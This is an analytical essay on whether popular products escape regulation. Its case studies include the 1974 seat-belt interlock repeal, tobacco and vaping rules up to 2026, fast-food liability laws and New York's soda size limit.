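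In *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020), Jerry Mashaw recalls that Congress got more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when Nixon forced out the prosecutor investigating him. The letter writers weren't a representative sample, since only people with new cars had an interlock, and those who already wore belts had less reason to write. At least one man, Robert Jones of New Jersey, wrote to complain about Belt-Mate rather than the interlock. But the House noticed "the volume and vehemence of constituent mail", as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* put it, and voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement.

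The final law, which President Ford signed in October 1974, stopped NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any belt buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Ford called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and an unacceptable intrusion into private life. He also urged all Americans to buckle up. Three years later, Congress responded to a similar outcry by blocking a ban on the sweetener saccharin.

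### One law, two kinds of rule

The same law tightened several rules for manufacturers. They now had to fix safety defects at no charge to the owner, by repairing or replacing the car or giving a refund, and the government had to issue safety standards for school buses within 15 months. The Department of Transportation gained the power to subpoena information and to make companies justify their claims about costs. The law also banned dealers and repair shops from disabling safety equipment, but it exempted seat-belt interlocks and buzzers, so any garage could now disconnect them.

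This is close to the comparison the popularity claim needs, because in a single vote on a single industry, Congress removed the rule that drivers felt and kept or strengthened rules they didn't. The test is imperfect because the two sets of rules didn't cost the industry the same. Officials who advised President Ford in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) pointed out that most manufacturers already fixed defects free of charge, and worried that the law would make it easier for companies to delay recalls in court.

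Another vote that year supports the same conclusion. Louis Wyman, the New Hampshire congressman who led the attack on the interlock, also tried to suspend pollution controls on cars until 1977, except in heavily polluted areas. The House rejected his proposal by 221 votes to 169 on 1 May 1974, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1974 Scorecard Vote* (1974). Pollution controls raised the price of cars and cost manufacturers a good deal, but drivers didn't have to do anything to comply with them before starting the car. The controls also protect the public, whereas a seat belt mostly protects its wearer, and legislators may have cared about that difference as much as the inconvenience.

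### Lobbying, engineering and compulsion

The account most suspicious of the industry gives drivers almost no role in the repeal. According to Mother Jones' *Ultimate Fix* (1977), Ford Motor Company promoted the interlock to the Nixon administration as a way to avoid air bags. After NHTSA adopted the interlock, the industry's lobbyists helped repeal it, leaving Ford with neither interlocks nor air bags. Some congressional staff said that Ford had written Wyman's amendment, but the magazine doesn't name them, and it was openly hostile to the company.

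The first half of the story has some truth to it. Interlocks did take the place of air bags, and Time noted that few House members seemed to realise their amendment would also hurt the air bag's prospects. The final law let NHTSA require air bags only if Congress didn't object within 60 days. Lobbying seems a good explanation for that clause, since hardly any drivers can have asked for it. It is a weaker explanation for the 339 to 49 vote on the interlock, which followed months of angry letters that no company is known to have organised. Allstate, an insurer, also lobbied on the other side, buying full-page newspaper advertisements that asked Congress to make air bags compulsory.

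Bad engineering made things worse. The belts were clumsy, the sensors were unreliable, and an unbelted driver couldn't even idle the engine or creep along a driveway. But better engineering might not have saved the interlock. For the 2004 study, NHTSA interviewed drivers about a gentler version that let unbelted drivers start the engine but not put the car in gear. More than 85% thought it would be effective, but fewer than half found it acceptable. By then three-quarters of Americans wore belts, so many of those interviewed would rarely have triggered it.

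The remaining explanation is the dislike of compulsion, which Ford gave as his own reason. *Auto Seat Belts*, a newspaper column of the time, objected to paying for the interlock and argued that in a free society people who didn't want safety devices should be free to take their chances. A 1978 national survey shows that people minded rules that compelled drivers more than rules that compelled carmakers. By two to one, they thought the government should require automatic protection in new cars instead of forcing drivers to buckle up, whether through an interlock or a fine.

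It's hard to tell whether drivers hated the interlock because they disliked compulsion or because they were attached to their cars. They might have hated one on a lawnmower just as much. But the episode does show that users of a popular product can defeat a rule that interrupts them several times a day. It isn't clear that drivers were also defending the car manufacturers in 1974, and they hadn't done so in 1966.

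### Belt laws and the eight-second chime

Drivers cannot always block rules that bind them. The United States has seat belt laws, even though only about 14% of Americans wore belts in 1984. When David Hollister, a Michigan legislator, proposed a fine for not wearing one, he received hate mail comparing him to Hitler.

Manufacturers now wanted drivers to be regulated. Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, ruled in 1984 that companies must phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the requirement if states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring people to wear seat belts by 1989. Cars already had belts, so these laws could spare manufacturers the expense of installing the new equipment. Companies set up a lobbying organisation, Traffic Safety Now, and Iacocca, by then at Chrysler, was among the executives who urged state legislators to pass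 belt laws. One member of the Nebraska Legislature (1985) complained in debate that the industry's sudden concern for safety was really about avoiding air bags.

By 1992 belt laws covered 93% of the population. But at least eight states had rejected them, and too many of the others had passed laws that fell short of Dole's conditions, so the industry had to fit air bags as well. Organised, well-funded interests had overcome widespread dislike of belt laws, though drivers still got concessions. As late as 2002, most states with belt laws let the police issue a ticket only after stopping a driver for something else. Belt use was 80% where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and 69% elsewhere. Drivers can also ignore a belt law much more easily than they can get around an engine that won't start unless the belt is fastened, because police can't watch every journey.

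People did adapt to seat belt laws. Officials in New York, the first state with such a law, reported 70% compliance in less than a year, and by the early 2000s the national figure was about 75%. Technical rules lagged far behind. After 1974 NHTSA required only a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of people driving rental cars with the chime wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The National Academies concluded in the summary of the 2004 study that the eight-second limit, which prevented NHTSA from requiring something better, had no scientific basis.

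Ford, again ahead of the other companies, had by then introduced a reminder that chimed on and off for up to five minutes, and early observations found belt use 7% higher in cars that had it. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers NHTSA interviewed called such reminders acceptable. Congress lifted the eight-second limit in 2012. The limit, a response to one year of angry letters, had kept an ineffective chime in place for 38 years, long after most drivers had stopped objecting to belts. In January 2025 NHTSA issued a rule requiring longer front-seat warnings and reminders for the back seat, but it is still barred from requiring an interlock.

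### When drivers change their minds

Opinion moved much faster on New York's congestion charge. The state planned to charge most drivers $15 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan from the end of June 2024. In April, a Siena College poll found 63% of the state's voters against the charge and 25% in favour. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it in June, citing the cost of living, while critics pointed to close congressional races in the suburbs. She revived it at $9 after the November elections, and it began on 5 January 2025. By March, Siena found that more New York City voters wanted to keep the charge than to end it, although opponents still outnumbered supporters statewide.

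Experience of the charge may not be the only reason. The price was lower than the one people had rejected, the pollsters had changed their question, and President Trump had tried to cancel the scheme in February, which probably increased support among some Democrats. Stockholm is a better test, because the city ran its charge as a trial for the first seven months of 2006 and then held a referendum. Most residents had opposed the idea beforehand, but traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth during the trial, and just over half of the city's voters chose to keep the charge.

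Stockholm's voters could judge the congestion charge by their own journeys, whereas Cincinnati's voters in 1923 had only predictions about the speed governor, mostly from its opponents. Smoke-free laws have also gained support after taking effect. Familiarity alone doesn't explain such changes, because many owners of 1974 cars came to hate the seat-belt interlock as they got to know it. Drivers who pay a congestion charge get emptier roads the same day, while the interlock annoyed drivers every morning and most of them never had a crash in which it would have saved their lives.

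## Tobacco: whether dependent users defend the product

Drivers hated the interlock because it could stop them from starting a car they needed. Smokers need their product in a more literal sense, because nicotine is addictive and many feel withdrawal within hours. If dependence alone made people defend an industry, smokers should have been more loyal political supporters than any other industry's customers.

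Tobacco companies had many users. The table lists the main American tobacco rules alongside the share of adults who smoked, according to the government's National Health Interview Survey.

| Year | Adults who smoked | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42% | Congress requires a mild warning on packs |
| 1970 | 37% | Congress bans radio and television advertising |
| 1974 | 37% | Cigarettes already exempt from the new consumer safety law; Minnesota's indoor smoking law follows in 1975 |
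| 1990 | 26% | Smoking ends on nearly all domestic flights |
| 1995 | 25% | California bans smoking in most workplaces |
| 2009 | 21% | Congress gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco |

Tobacco rules became stricter as the number of smokers fell, as we would expect if popular products win lighter regulation. But people were also learning how dangerous cigarettes were, which would have led them both to quit and to demand stricter rules even if popularity had no effect.

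### Who wanted the early rules to be weak

Early cigarette rules were weak, but their details suggest that smokers' votes weren't the main reason. In 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission decided to require a blunt warning in every cigarette advertisement and on packs. Congress replaced this with a line on the pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and barred the commission until 1969 from requiring warnings in advertisements. A warning in a magazine wouldn't have burdened smokers, so this restriction protected the companies.

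The tobacco companies had good access to Congress. Their chief lobbyist, Earle Clements, was a former senator from Kentucky and a friend of President Johnson, and legislators from tobacco-growing states held many committee chairs. The companies had also spent a decade disputing the science, beginning with a 1954 newspaper advertisement that promised independent research. In 1958 only 44% of Americans told Gallup that smoking caused cancer, compared with 78% in 1968.

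The cigarette companies had a reason to accept the broadcasting ban, even though it looks like a defeat for them. Since 1967, broadcasters that ran cigarette advertisements had also had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. The ban ended most of those messages along with the advertisements, and smokers could still buy the same cigarettes.

Smokers' reactions may have mattered more to the exemptions from product safety law. Congress left tobacco out of the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972. Campaigners then asked the new safety commission to ban the cigarettes with the most tar under an older law on hazardous substances, and a court held that the commission had the power to do so. Congress removed that power in 1976. The ban would have taken some smokers' brands off the shelves, so legislators had smokers to think about as well as growers and manufacturers.

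Researchers disagree about how much the industry's money influenced votes in Congress. Douglas Luke and Melissa Krauss studied votes from 1997 to 2000 and found that members who received more money from tobacco companies voted in the industry's favor more often. But companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. John Wright, a political scientist who examined votes over two decades, attributed most of the pattern to ideology, party and tobacco-growing constituencies. Neither explanation depends on smokers voting as a bloc, and such a bloc would have been weak. When Karen Albright and colleagues surveyed adults in Colorado, daily smokers were much less likely than non-smokers to have voted.

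By 2009 the industry had split over FDA authority. Philip Morris, the largest company, supported it, while competitors complained that advertising limits would lock in Philip Morris's lead. This split is closer to Stigler's account of regulation than to any explanation based on customers.

### What smokers say they want

Unlike the contented users of most popular products, many smokers wish they had never started. In a survey of more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues found that about 90% would not start smoking if they could live their lives again. Regret was lower in a 2014 American survey, at around 72%. In 2015 about two-thirds of American smokers told government researchers that they wanted to quit, but only 7% had recently done so.

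In a Philip Morris poll, smokers were about as likely as non-smokers to support rules on cigarette makers. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand, and Philip Morris hired pollsters to interview 2,000 adults across the country. Velicer and Glantz (2015) report in *Hiding in the Shadows*, using the company's internal documents, that 74% of smokers and 73% of non-smokers favoured ingredient disclosure, which placed no restrictions on smokers. Similarly, 56% of smokers and 58% of non-smokers agreed that tobacco sales and marketing had too little regulation.

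Whether people smoke makes a large difference to their views on rules that restrict smokers. Donald Green and Ann Gerken analysed Californian surveys from the 1980s and found smokers far more hostile than non-smokers to cigarette taxes and limits on where they could smoke. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) is the fullest collection of such evidence, reviewing 200 studies of attitudes to rules on tobacco, alcohol, diet and exercise. Smokers were usually less supportive of tobacco rules than people who had quit or never smoked, and in most of the alcohol studies regular drinkers were less supportive of strict alcohol rules. The pattern didn't hold for food and exercise, where only six studies looked for it and four found no significant link.

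People also preferred mild measures. In one poll cited in the review, 82% supported labels on drinks and 45% supported a minimum price, although there was good evidence for minimum pricing and labels had no record of reducing drinking. Respondents accepted intrusive rules more readily when the rules applied to businesses instead of individuals, but that finding comes from a single study. Even so, 99 of the 105 studies that measured absolute support found a majority for some kind of intervention. Nearly half of the 200 studies came from the United States and only ten were experiments, so the review is better evidence of what users think than of whether using a product changed their minds.

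### Smokers who welcome a limit

Some smokers support rules that restrict them, which is odd if they are simply protecting a pleasure. In 2001, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi offered an explanation in which smokers look ahead but give extra weight to the present. In an older theory of addiction, by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, smokers weigh the future consistently and smoke because it is worth it to them.

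Suppose a cigarette brings a smoker 5 units of pleasure at once and 8 units of harm later, and she counts everything in the future at half its value. Leave aside the way each cigarette feeds the habit. Smoking now is worth

5 − (0.5 × 8) = 1

so she lights up. Seen from today, tomorrow's cigarette is worth

0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5

so she plans not to smoke it. When tomorrow comes, the first sum applies again and she smokes. A tax worth slightly more than 1 unit, payable on the spot, would stop her. Today she would be glad of such a tax as long as it began tomorrow. A smoker who wrongly believes she is about to quit unaided would see no need for it.

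Joni Hersch tested a version of this idea in 2005, using a large government survey. She found that smokers who planned to quit, especially those who had already tried and failed, were more likely to favour bans on smoking in public places. People who try to quit may simply worry more about smoke. But Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan also found that in the United States and Canada, the kinds of people likely to smoke reported being happier after cigarette taxes rose, which is hard to explain if a tax only takes their money.

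On 29 March 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in virtually all indoor workplaces, including pubs. To track changes in opinion, Fong and colleagues interviewed 769 Irish smokers shortly before the law took effect and followed them up eight to nine months after, along with a comparison group of 416 in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet.

| Irish smokers who supported a total ban in | Before | After |
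|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs and bars | 13% | 46% |

By the second survey, 83% of the Irish smokers called the law good or very good. British smokers showed no comparable change, so a general shift in attitudes is unlikely to explain the Irish result. Some of the Irish smokers may have come to accept a rule they couldn't change. They had also found that they could still go to the pub and smoke outside.

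Diepeveen and colleagues found that support for smoking bans also rose elsewhere once the bans were in force, and rose more among smokers than among others. But in three studies, support for intrusive alcohol controls fell over time. A politician therefore can't count on users coming to support a restriction as Ireland's smokers did.

### Smokers' rights groups

Cigarette companies couldn't rely on such reluctant customers to organise themselves, so they tried to organise them. In Britain a group called Forest began campaigning for smokers in 1979, funded mostly by the industry. In the United States the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance in 1993 with money from Philip Morris. The alliance claimed about 3 million members, many of them signed up by paid recruiters in bars and bowling alleys. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues,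 2023) describes such groups as ready-made networks for opposing restrictions, which also made the industry's position look independent.

The groups gave reporters a smoker to quote against any new restriction, sent letters to local councillors and filled public meetings. But they couldn't deliver as many votes as their membership lists suggested. In 1994 Philip Morris and other companies backed a Californian ballot measure, Proposition 188, that would have replaced strict local smoking rules and the state's new workplace law with weaker ones. The industry spent far more than its opponents, but 71% of voters rejected the measure. The alliance closed at the end of the decade, after California's bars had also gone smoke-free.

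Philip Morris's plans show that it expected little help from smokers. Velicer and Glantz found that its consultants in Massachusetts recruited petrol companies, convenience stores and food trade associations to oppose ingredient disclosure. The consultants argued that the ingredients of Big Mac sauce might have to be disclosed next. To oppose a similar bill in Vermont, the company drafted postcards for restaurant customers to sign, which warned against "singling out one product that happens to be in disfavor". The Vermont bill died in committee before the company needed the full plan, and the courts blocked the disclosure requirement in Massachusetts.

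A company can write a letter for its users to sign, but most smokers regretted their habit and many partly agreed with the people trying to restrict it. Signing up for a smokers' group in a bar, like tapping a button in Uber's app, was weak evidence of how someone would vote. Once journalists traced the groups' money to the industry, officials could dismiss even the sincere members as a front.

### Vapers and the 2019 flavour ban

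E-cigarette users defended their product in a way that smokers never did. Many adult vapers depended on nicotine as smokers do, but they also liked vaping and believed it had saved their lives after they had tried for years to stop smoking. They met in vape shops whose owners would lose their businesses under a ban. The conservative activist Grover Norquist called these shops the "megachurches" of the movement, according to KFF Health News' *‘We Vape, We Vote’*.

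Many of the campaigners outside the United States also seem to be volunteers. *Global survey of consumer organizations advocating for safer nicotine products* (Jerzyński, Harding and Stimson, 2023) covered 52 groups and found only 13 paid workers and a combined budget of $309,810. None of the groups reported receiving money from tobacco companies. But the answers came from the groups' own leaders, and a harm-reduction agency they already trusted ran the survey.

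On 11 September 2019 President Trump announced that his administration would take flavoured e-cigarettes off the market. Vaping among high school students had risen from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5%, and a lung disease that officials later tied mainly to illicit cannabis products had begun killing people. Two days later Paul Blair of Americans for Tax Reform, Norquist's group, began warning of electoral disaster. His article, the Washington Examiner's *Banning flavored e-cigarettes might cost Trump reelection*, compared the number of adult vapers in key states with the margins of the 2016 election:

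| State | Adult vapers | Trump's 2016 margin | Republican-leaning vapers who would have to stay home to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 422,000 | under 11,000 | 9% |
| Wisconsin | 267,000 | 22,748 | 30% |
| Pennsylvania | 450,000 | 44,292 | 35% |
| Florida | 904,000 | 112,911 | 44% |

Blair supplied the first two columns. The last column is a rough check on them. It uses the 61.4% turnout he assumed and assumes that 46% of voting vapers, the share that favoured Republicans in an industry poll, would otherwise have backed Trump. If these Trump supporters switched to the Democrat instead of staying home, half as many would be enough. So the threat was plausible in Michigan but doubtful in Florida, where a vaping ban would have had to drive away almost half of Trump's vaping supporters. Blair also listed Minnesota, with 172,000 vapers, but Hillary Clinton had won that state.

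Axios' *GOP allies warn vaping ban will sink Trump in 2020*, which gave a slightly lower count for Florida, said the argument assumed that vapers were Trump voters, would give up vaping if they lost the flavours, would vote on that issue alone, and would expect the Democrat to treat them better. An industry lobbyist told Axios that worried suburban mothers lacked vapers' "voter intensity". A year before the election, Trump was hearing a version of the argument that 15 voters can outweigh 60 if they care more about the issue.

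The industry then sought evidence of that intensity. The Vapor Technology Association, a trade group, commissioned a poll from McLaughlin & Associates, which had worked for Trump in 2016. The firm surveyed vapers in 17 states, nearly 4,700 of them according to The Washington Times (2020). In the results published by Americans for Tax Reform, 83% said they were likely to decide their vote solely on vaping, and 74% were less likely to vote for Trump if he banned flavours. But the respondents were among the industry's most grateful customers, since 94% said they had stopped smoking thanks to vaping, and 84% had once smoked at least a pack a day. They also had a reason to answer strongly, because doing so might help to remove a threat to the product.

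Polls of the general public, by contrast, found more support than opposition. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Poll* (2019) found 73% of likely voters in favour of Trump's plan and 22% against, with support from 74% of Republicans. KFF's *Data Note* (2019), from a health research organisation that was neutral in the dispute, found a much narrower majority of 52% to 44%, with 63% of adults under 30 opposed. In North Carolina, one of Blair's battleground states, ECU (2019), East Carolina University's polling operation, concluded that a ban on all vaping products would have much more support than opposition. None of these polls showed how many supporters would change their vote over the issue.

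There was little evidence that vapers swayed elections. They claimed credit for Senator Ron Johnson's surprise win in Wisconsin in 2016, after a political operative who owned an online vape store distributed some 400,000 postcards. Johnson thanked them. His opponent's campaign manager told KFF Health News that he had seen no data to support the claim and attributed the win to voters whom Trump had brought out. In New Mexico, vapers celebrated the defeat of Liz Thomson, a state legislator who lost by 374 votes in 2014 after supporting a tax on e-cigarettes. She called the loss a fluke and later won the seat back.

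Trump believed the warnings, or at least didn't want to test them. On 4 November, during a flight to a rally, he refused to sign the decision memo for the flavor ban, which regulators were ready to announce the next morning. Advisers quoted in The Day's *Why Trump pulled back from ban on e-cigarette flavors* said he feared the ban would eliminate jobs and lose him votes. His campaign manager, Brad Parscale, had shown him internal polling in which vapers abandoned him, and he had seen protesters at his events. One official said he had pursued the ban only because his wife and daughter wanted it.

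This is the clearest case so far of a president giving up a rule with majority support because he expected its users to punish him. But it doesn't show how much influence the users had on their own, because shop owners defending their livelihoods were among the loudest protesters, and Norquist's organisation gave the vapers access to the White House that they wouldn't have had alone. Trump lost Michigan in 2020 despite satisfying its vapers, and he also lost Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

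The FDA's January 2020 policy closely matched the pattern of protest. The agency would act first against flavoured cartridges, which Juul, the market leader, had made popular with teenagers, but it spared menthol and tobacco flavours. Vape shops could keep selling bottled liquids for the time being, and the agency expected "minimal impact" on the shops, as quoted by Consultant360. The small shops seemed to fare better than the biggest company, which may suggest that money alone did not decide the policy. However, the rule affected Juul less than it appears to have, because the company had already stopped selling its sweet and mint flavours. Teenagers moved to disposable devices, which the policy had also spared. The share of high school vapers who used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020.

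### Flavours since 2020

Vapers had less success where no politician needed their votes. The FDA later rejected applications for millions of flavoured products, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously backed its approach in one such case. Tobacco companies forced a referendum on a California law against selling most flavoured tobacco and vapes, and in 2022 about 63% of voters chose to keep the law. As in Austin's referendum, the majority outvoted a minority that cared intensely about the issue.

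Presidents remained nervous about restricting tobacco. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and the Biden administration put it off in April 2024, seven months before an election. Most Black smokers choose menthol, and the White House had heard warnings that it would lose Black votes over a ban. Some of the civil rights groups opposing the ban had taken tobacco money. Trump, who had promised during the campaign to "save vaping", withdrew the proposal when he returned to office.

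In May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised four products from the company Glas, including the first fruit-flavoured vapes it had ever approved. In a memo described in Perrone's *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), the agency acknowledged that the mango and blueberry versions were not significantly better than tobacco flavour at getting smokers to switch, a test that earlier flavoured products had met. It excused Glas because users must unlock each device, which it thought would stop teenagers from using it. That month the agency also published guidelines that let companies sell some products before it has finished reviewing them. Some officials who enforce vaping rules learned of the guidelines the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

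Trump asked advisers what his base thought about vapes before he pressed the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, to move faster, according to reporting summarised by Fortune (2026). The White House said that only science had guided it. A week before the FDA changed its policy, a tobacco company gave $5 million to a political committee that Trump supports, according to Mediaite's *Trump's FDA Reversed Policy on Flavored Vapes*. KFF Health News' *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* reports that the trade group behind the 2019 poll had given $1.25 million to his inauguration, and that Trump had bought tobacco shares in March. Makary resigned on 12 May and in November accused the White House of giving in to lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). Vapers' votes are a better explanation for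 2019, when Trump backed down during a visible revolt, than for 2026, when users had no new ban to revolt against. Lobbying explains more of the 2026 change.

The rules have continued to loosen. Anderson's *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (2026) reports that in August a federal appeals court threw out FDA decisions that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavoured products. The court found that the agency had unlawfully imposed what amounted to a ban. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes the agency's promise in September to simplify its approval process, which had a huge backlog.

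### Bans for people who don't smoke yet

Some governments have sought to end smoking without taking cigarettes from current smokers. A generational ban forbids shops from ever selling tobacco to people born after a certain date. New Zealand passed the first national one in December 2022, for anyone born from 2009 onwards. In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons voted 366 to 41 in March 2025 for a bill with the same birth date, to take effect on 1 January 2027. The oldest people it covers turn 18 that day, so no adult loses an existing right to buy cigarettes. The Maldives began a generational ban in November 2025, for people born from 2007 onwards.

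A rule like this avoids opposition from dependent smokers, since the people it will bind are mostly too young to vote and few of them smoke, but others may still oppose it. New Zealand's new coalition government repealed its law in February 2024, before the sales ban had begun. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, had said that the tobacco tax revenue preserved by the repeal would help pay for tax cuts. The law would also have removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes and cut the number of shops selling them from about 6,000 to 600. Current smokers would have noticed both measures, and small shopkeepers had campaigned against them.

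## Fast food and soft drinks: bans, taxes and personal responsibility

Food companies could argue that any harm came from their customers' own choices, since everybody has to eat, one meal does little harm, and someone who gains weight over ten years has usually eaten in many different places. Few people regret eating hamburgers the way most smokers regret starting to smoke. Cigarette companies found the personal-choice defence harder to sustain once people accepted that nicotine was addictive.

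Many Americans agreed with the food companies. When the polling firm Ipsos (2009) asked who was most responsible for Americans being overweight, 62% named the individuals, down from 77% in 2004. In both years, only 8% named fast food restaurants. This belief can protect an industry whether or not people like its products, since someone who never eats fast food can also think customers should look after themselves.

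### Hamburgers in court

In 2002 a New York lawyer, Samuel Hirsch, brought two lawsuits that blamed fast food for his clients' obesity. The first client, 56-year-old Caesar Barber, withdrew his complaint. The second suit, *Pelman v. McDonald's*, concerned obese teenagers, and a federal judge dismissed it in January 2003. The judge held that everyone knew the consequences of eating too much fast food, so McDonald's had no duty to warn of them. He said customers might well not know that the food was addictive, if it was, but he found the claim vague and the science unsettled. Brown (2026), in *Cheeseburger Kingpins*, argues that courts should recognise food addiction, and describes how close the judge came to taking it seriously. The plaintiffs left addiction out of their revised complaint, and the case ended in 2010 when the court refused to let them sue on behalf of a larger group.

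The personal responsibility defence works only if customers know the risk and can avoid it, so addiction threatened it. Tobacco companies had also won their cases for decades before agreeing to pay American states $206 billion. Some suits against food companies had succeeded on other grounds. McDonald's settled one over mislabelled ingredients for $12 million, according to Mondaq (2004).

The industry turned to legislators, and in June 2003 Louisiana passed the first "cheeseburger bill", a law barring people from suing food companies over weight gain. Twelve more states had followed by early 2005, Insurance Journal (2005) reported, and the total reached 26 by 2013. The National Restaurant Association was the main backer and paid for most of the lobbying, according to *Do 'Cheeseburger Bills' Work?* (Carpenter and Tello-Trillo, 2015). Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, lobbied for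 a federal version and at the time also controlled the food manufacturer Kraft.

Many of the state laws have nearly identical wording. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which also supplied model bills in Uber's disputes, approved a template called the *Commonsense Consumption Act* in January 2004. Louisiana's law came earlier, so the council helped to spread the idea but didn't invent it. The template gives companies more protection than a customer annoyed by frivolous lawsuits would think to ask for. Until a judge has decided whether to dismiss the case, it normally halts discovery, the stage at which plaintiffs can demand the kind of internal company documents that had helped smokers win large awards. The template also covers claims by government bodies.

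Ric Keller, a Florida Republican and self-described fast food lover, sponsored a federal bill. The House passed it by 276 votes to 139 in 2004 and by 306 to 120 in October 2005, but the Senate never passed it. In the second House debate (Congressional Record, 2005), Bob Filner of California proposed an exception for children aged eight or under, who can hardly choose their diet freely. Chris Cannon of Utah replied that parents could turn off the television and teach their children what to eat. Bobby Scott of Virginia objected that the House was trying court cases in a place "where politics and popularity will be considered".

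Popularity probably made the bills easier to pass. In a 2003 poll that the restaurant association publicised, 90% of voters thought such suits were frivolous, according to Pizza Marketplace's *New poll finds majority of U.S. electorate views obesity lawsuits as frivolous* (2003). But customers don't seem to have written to legislators in large numbers before the votes. QSRweb's *NRA responds to personal consumption responsibility act* (2007) describes the coalition behind the federal bill as a group of business organisations. Customers had little reason to join, because the lawsuits hadn't taken anything off the menu. Supporters could argue only that restaurants would raise prices to cover their legal costs.

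Legislators also had restaurant jobs to think about, since every district has restaurants. And at least one governor, Jim Doyle of Wisconsin, saw no danger in vetoing a cheeseburger bill. He called the 2004 bill "a solution in search of a problem", though his state later adopted one.

Supporters had promised that the laws would make people take more care of themselves. Carpenter and Tello-Trillo compared states before and after they passed such a law, and found that heavier residents became more likely to say they were trying to lose weight and reported eating more fruit and vegetables. Their weight didn't measurably change. The supporters' theory assumes that people had been eating carelessly because they could always sue, and the two researchers concede that few people may have thought this way.

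### What people will accept

Lawsuits cost customers almost nothing, so rules about labels, sizes and prices are a better test of whether people will defend a product. In a poll reported by USA Today (2003), 62% of Americans wanted restaurants to list calories and other nutrition facts on menus, while 59% opposed a special tax on junk food. The pattern was similar ten years later, when about 70% supported calorie counts, nearly six in ten opposed taxes on unhealthy food, and three-quarters opposed limits on what people could buy (Medical Xpress, 2013).

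Surveys like these ask the same people about several policies, so a mild policy may seem more acceptable next to a harsh one. In *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption*, Reynolds, Archer and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by asking each person about only one policy. They randomly assigned 7,058 people in England to 36 groups, one for each combination of four policies, three products and three amounts of evidence that the policy worked. The table shows support among people who saw no evidence.

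| Policy | Alcohol | Tobacco | High-calorie snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic warning label | 76% | 89% | 71% |
| Smaller servings or packs | 52% | 68% | 57% |
| Higher price | 48% | 74% | 50% |
| No sales in corner shops | 44% | 62% | 33% |

Each figure comes from about 200 people and could be off by about seven points, but the gap between labels and everything else is too large to be due to chance. Telling people that research showed the policy would work raised average support from 60% to 63%. Adding that it would change behaviour by 10% raised support to 65%, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

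As in Diepeveen's review, people's snack consumption affected their support for regulation less than smoking did. Half of frequent snackers supported the snack policies, while 39% of daily smokers supported the tobacco policies. With other differences held constant, eating ten more snacks a week lowered support for snack policies by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, whereas being a smoker lowered support for tobacco policies by more than one point.

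The experiment didn't measure intensity, and it described the tax simply as a price rise, although governments can design taxes that customers hardly see.

### Calorie counts and large cups

Restaurants at first fought even mild rules such as calorie labeling. New York City ordered chains to put calories on their menus, and the state's restaurant association sued twice, finally losing in 2009. *The Rules of Consumption* (2011) recounts several failed attempts to pass a national law before Congress included a labeling requirement for chains with 20 or more outlets in the health reform of March 2010. By then the National Restaurant Association supported it, because a single national standard would replace a growing number of local ones. Even so, regulators didn't enforce the rule until May 2018.

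Customers accepted calorie labels but mostly ignored them. Reynolds and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the labels could cut the calories people buy per meal by 7.8%. In 2025 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, put the reduction at 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal.

In May 2012 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, proposed a restriction that people would notice, barring restaurants, cinemas and street vendors from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces (just under half a litre). Customers could still buy two drinks, and convenience stores were exempt because the state regulated them. In a New York Times poll that August, 60% of residents opposed the limit and 36% supported it.

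The drinks industry funded a coalition called New Yorkers for Beverage Choices, which collected signatures from hundreds of thousands of people. Another group, the Center for Consumer Freedom, ran a full-page advertisement that showed the mayor dressed as a nanny. Restaurants and food companies paid for the group, which had started in the 1990s with money from Philip Morris.

Mayor Bloomberg went ahead anyway, and in September 2012 the city's Board of Health, whose members he had appointed, approved the limit with no votes against. He was in his last term, which may be why he could ignore the polls. The industry also sued, and a judge blocked the limit the day before it was due to start. In June 2014 New York's highest court ruled 4–2 against the city, holding that the board had made a policy decision that belonged to elected legislators.

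Culpepper and Thelen expect courts to check popular companies, but in New York judges sided with the companies against a mayor who no longer needed consumers' votes. The limit's unpopularity may still have mattered indirectly, because the mayor would not have had to rely on the health board if he could have won a vote in the city council.

### Three taxes at about the same rate

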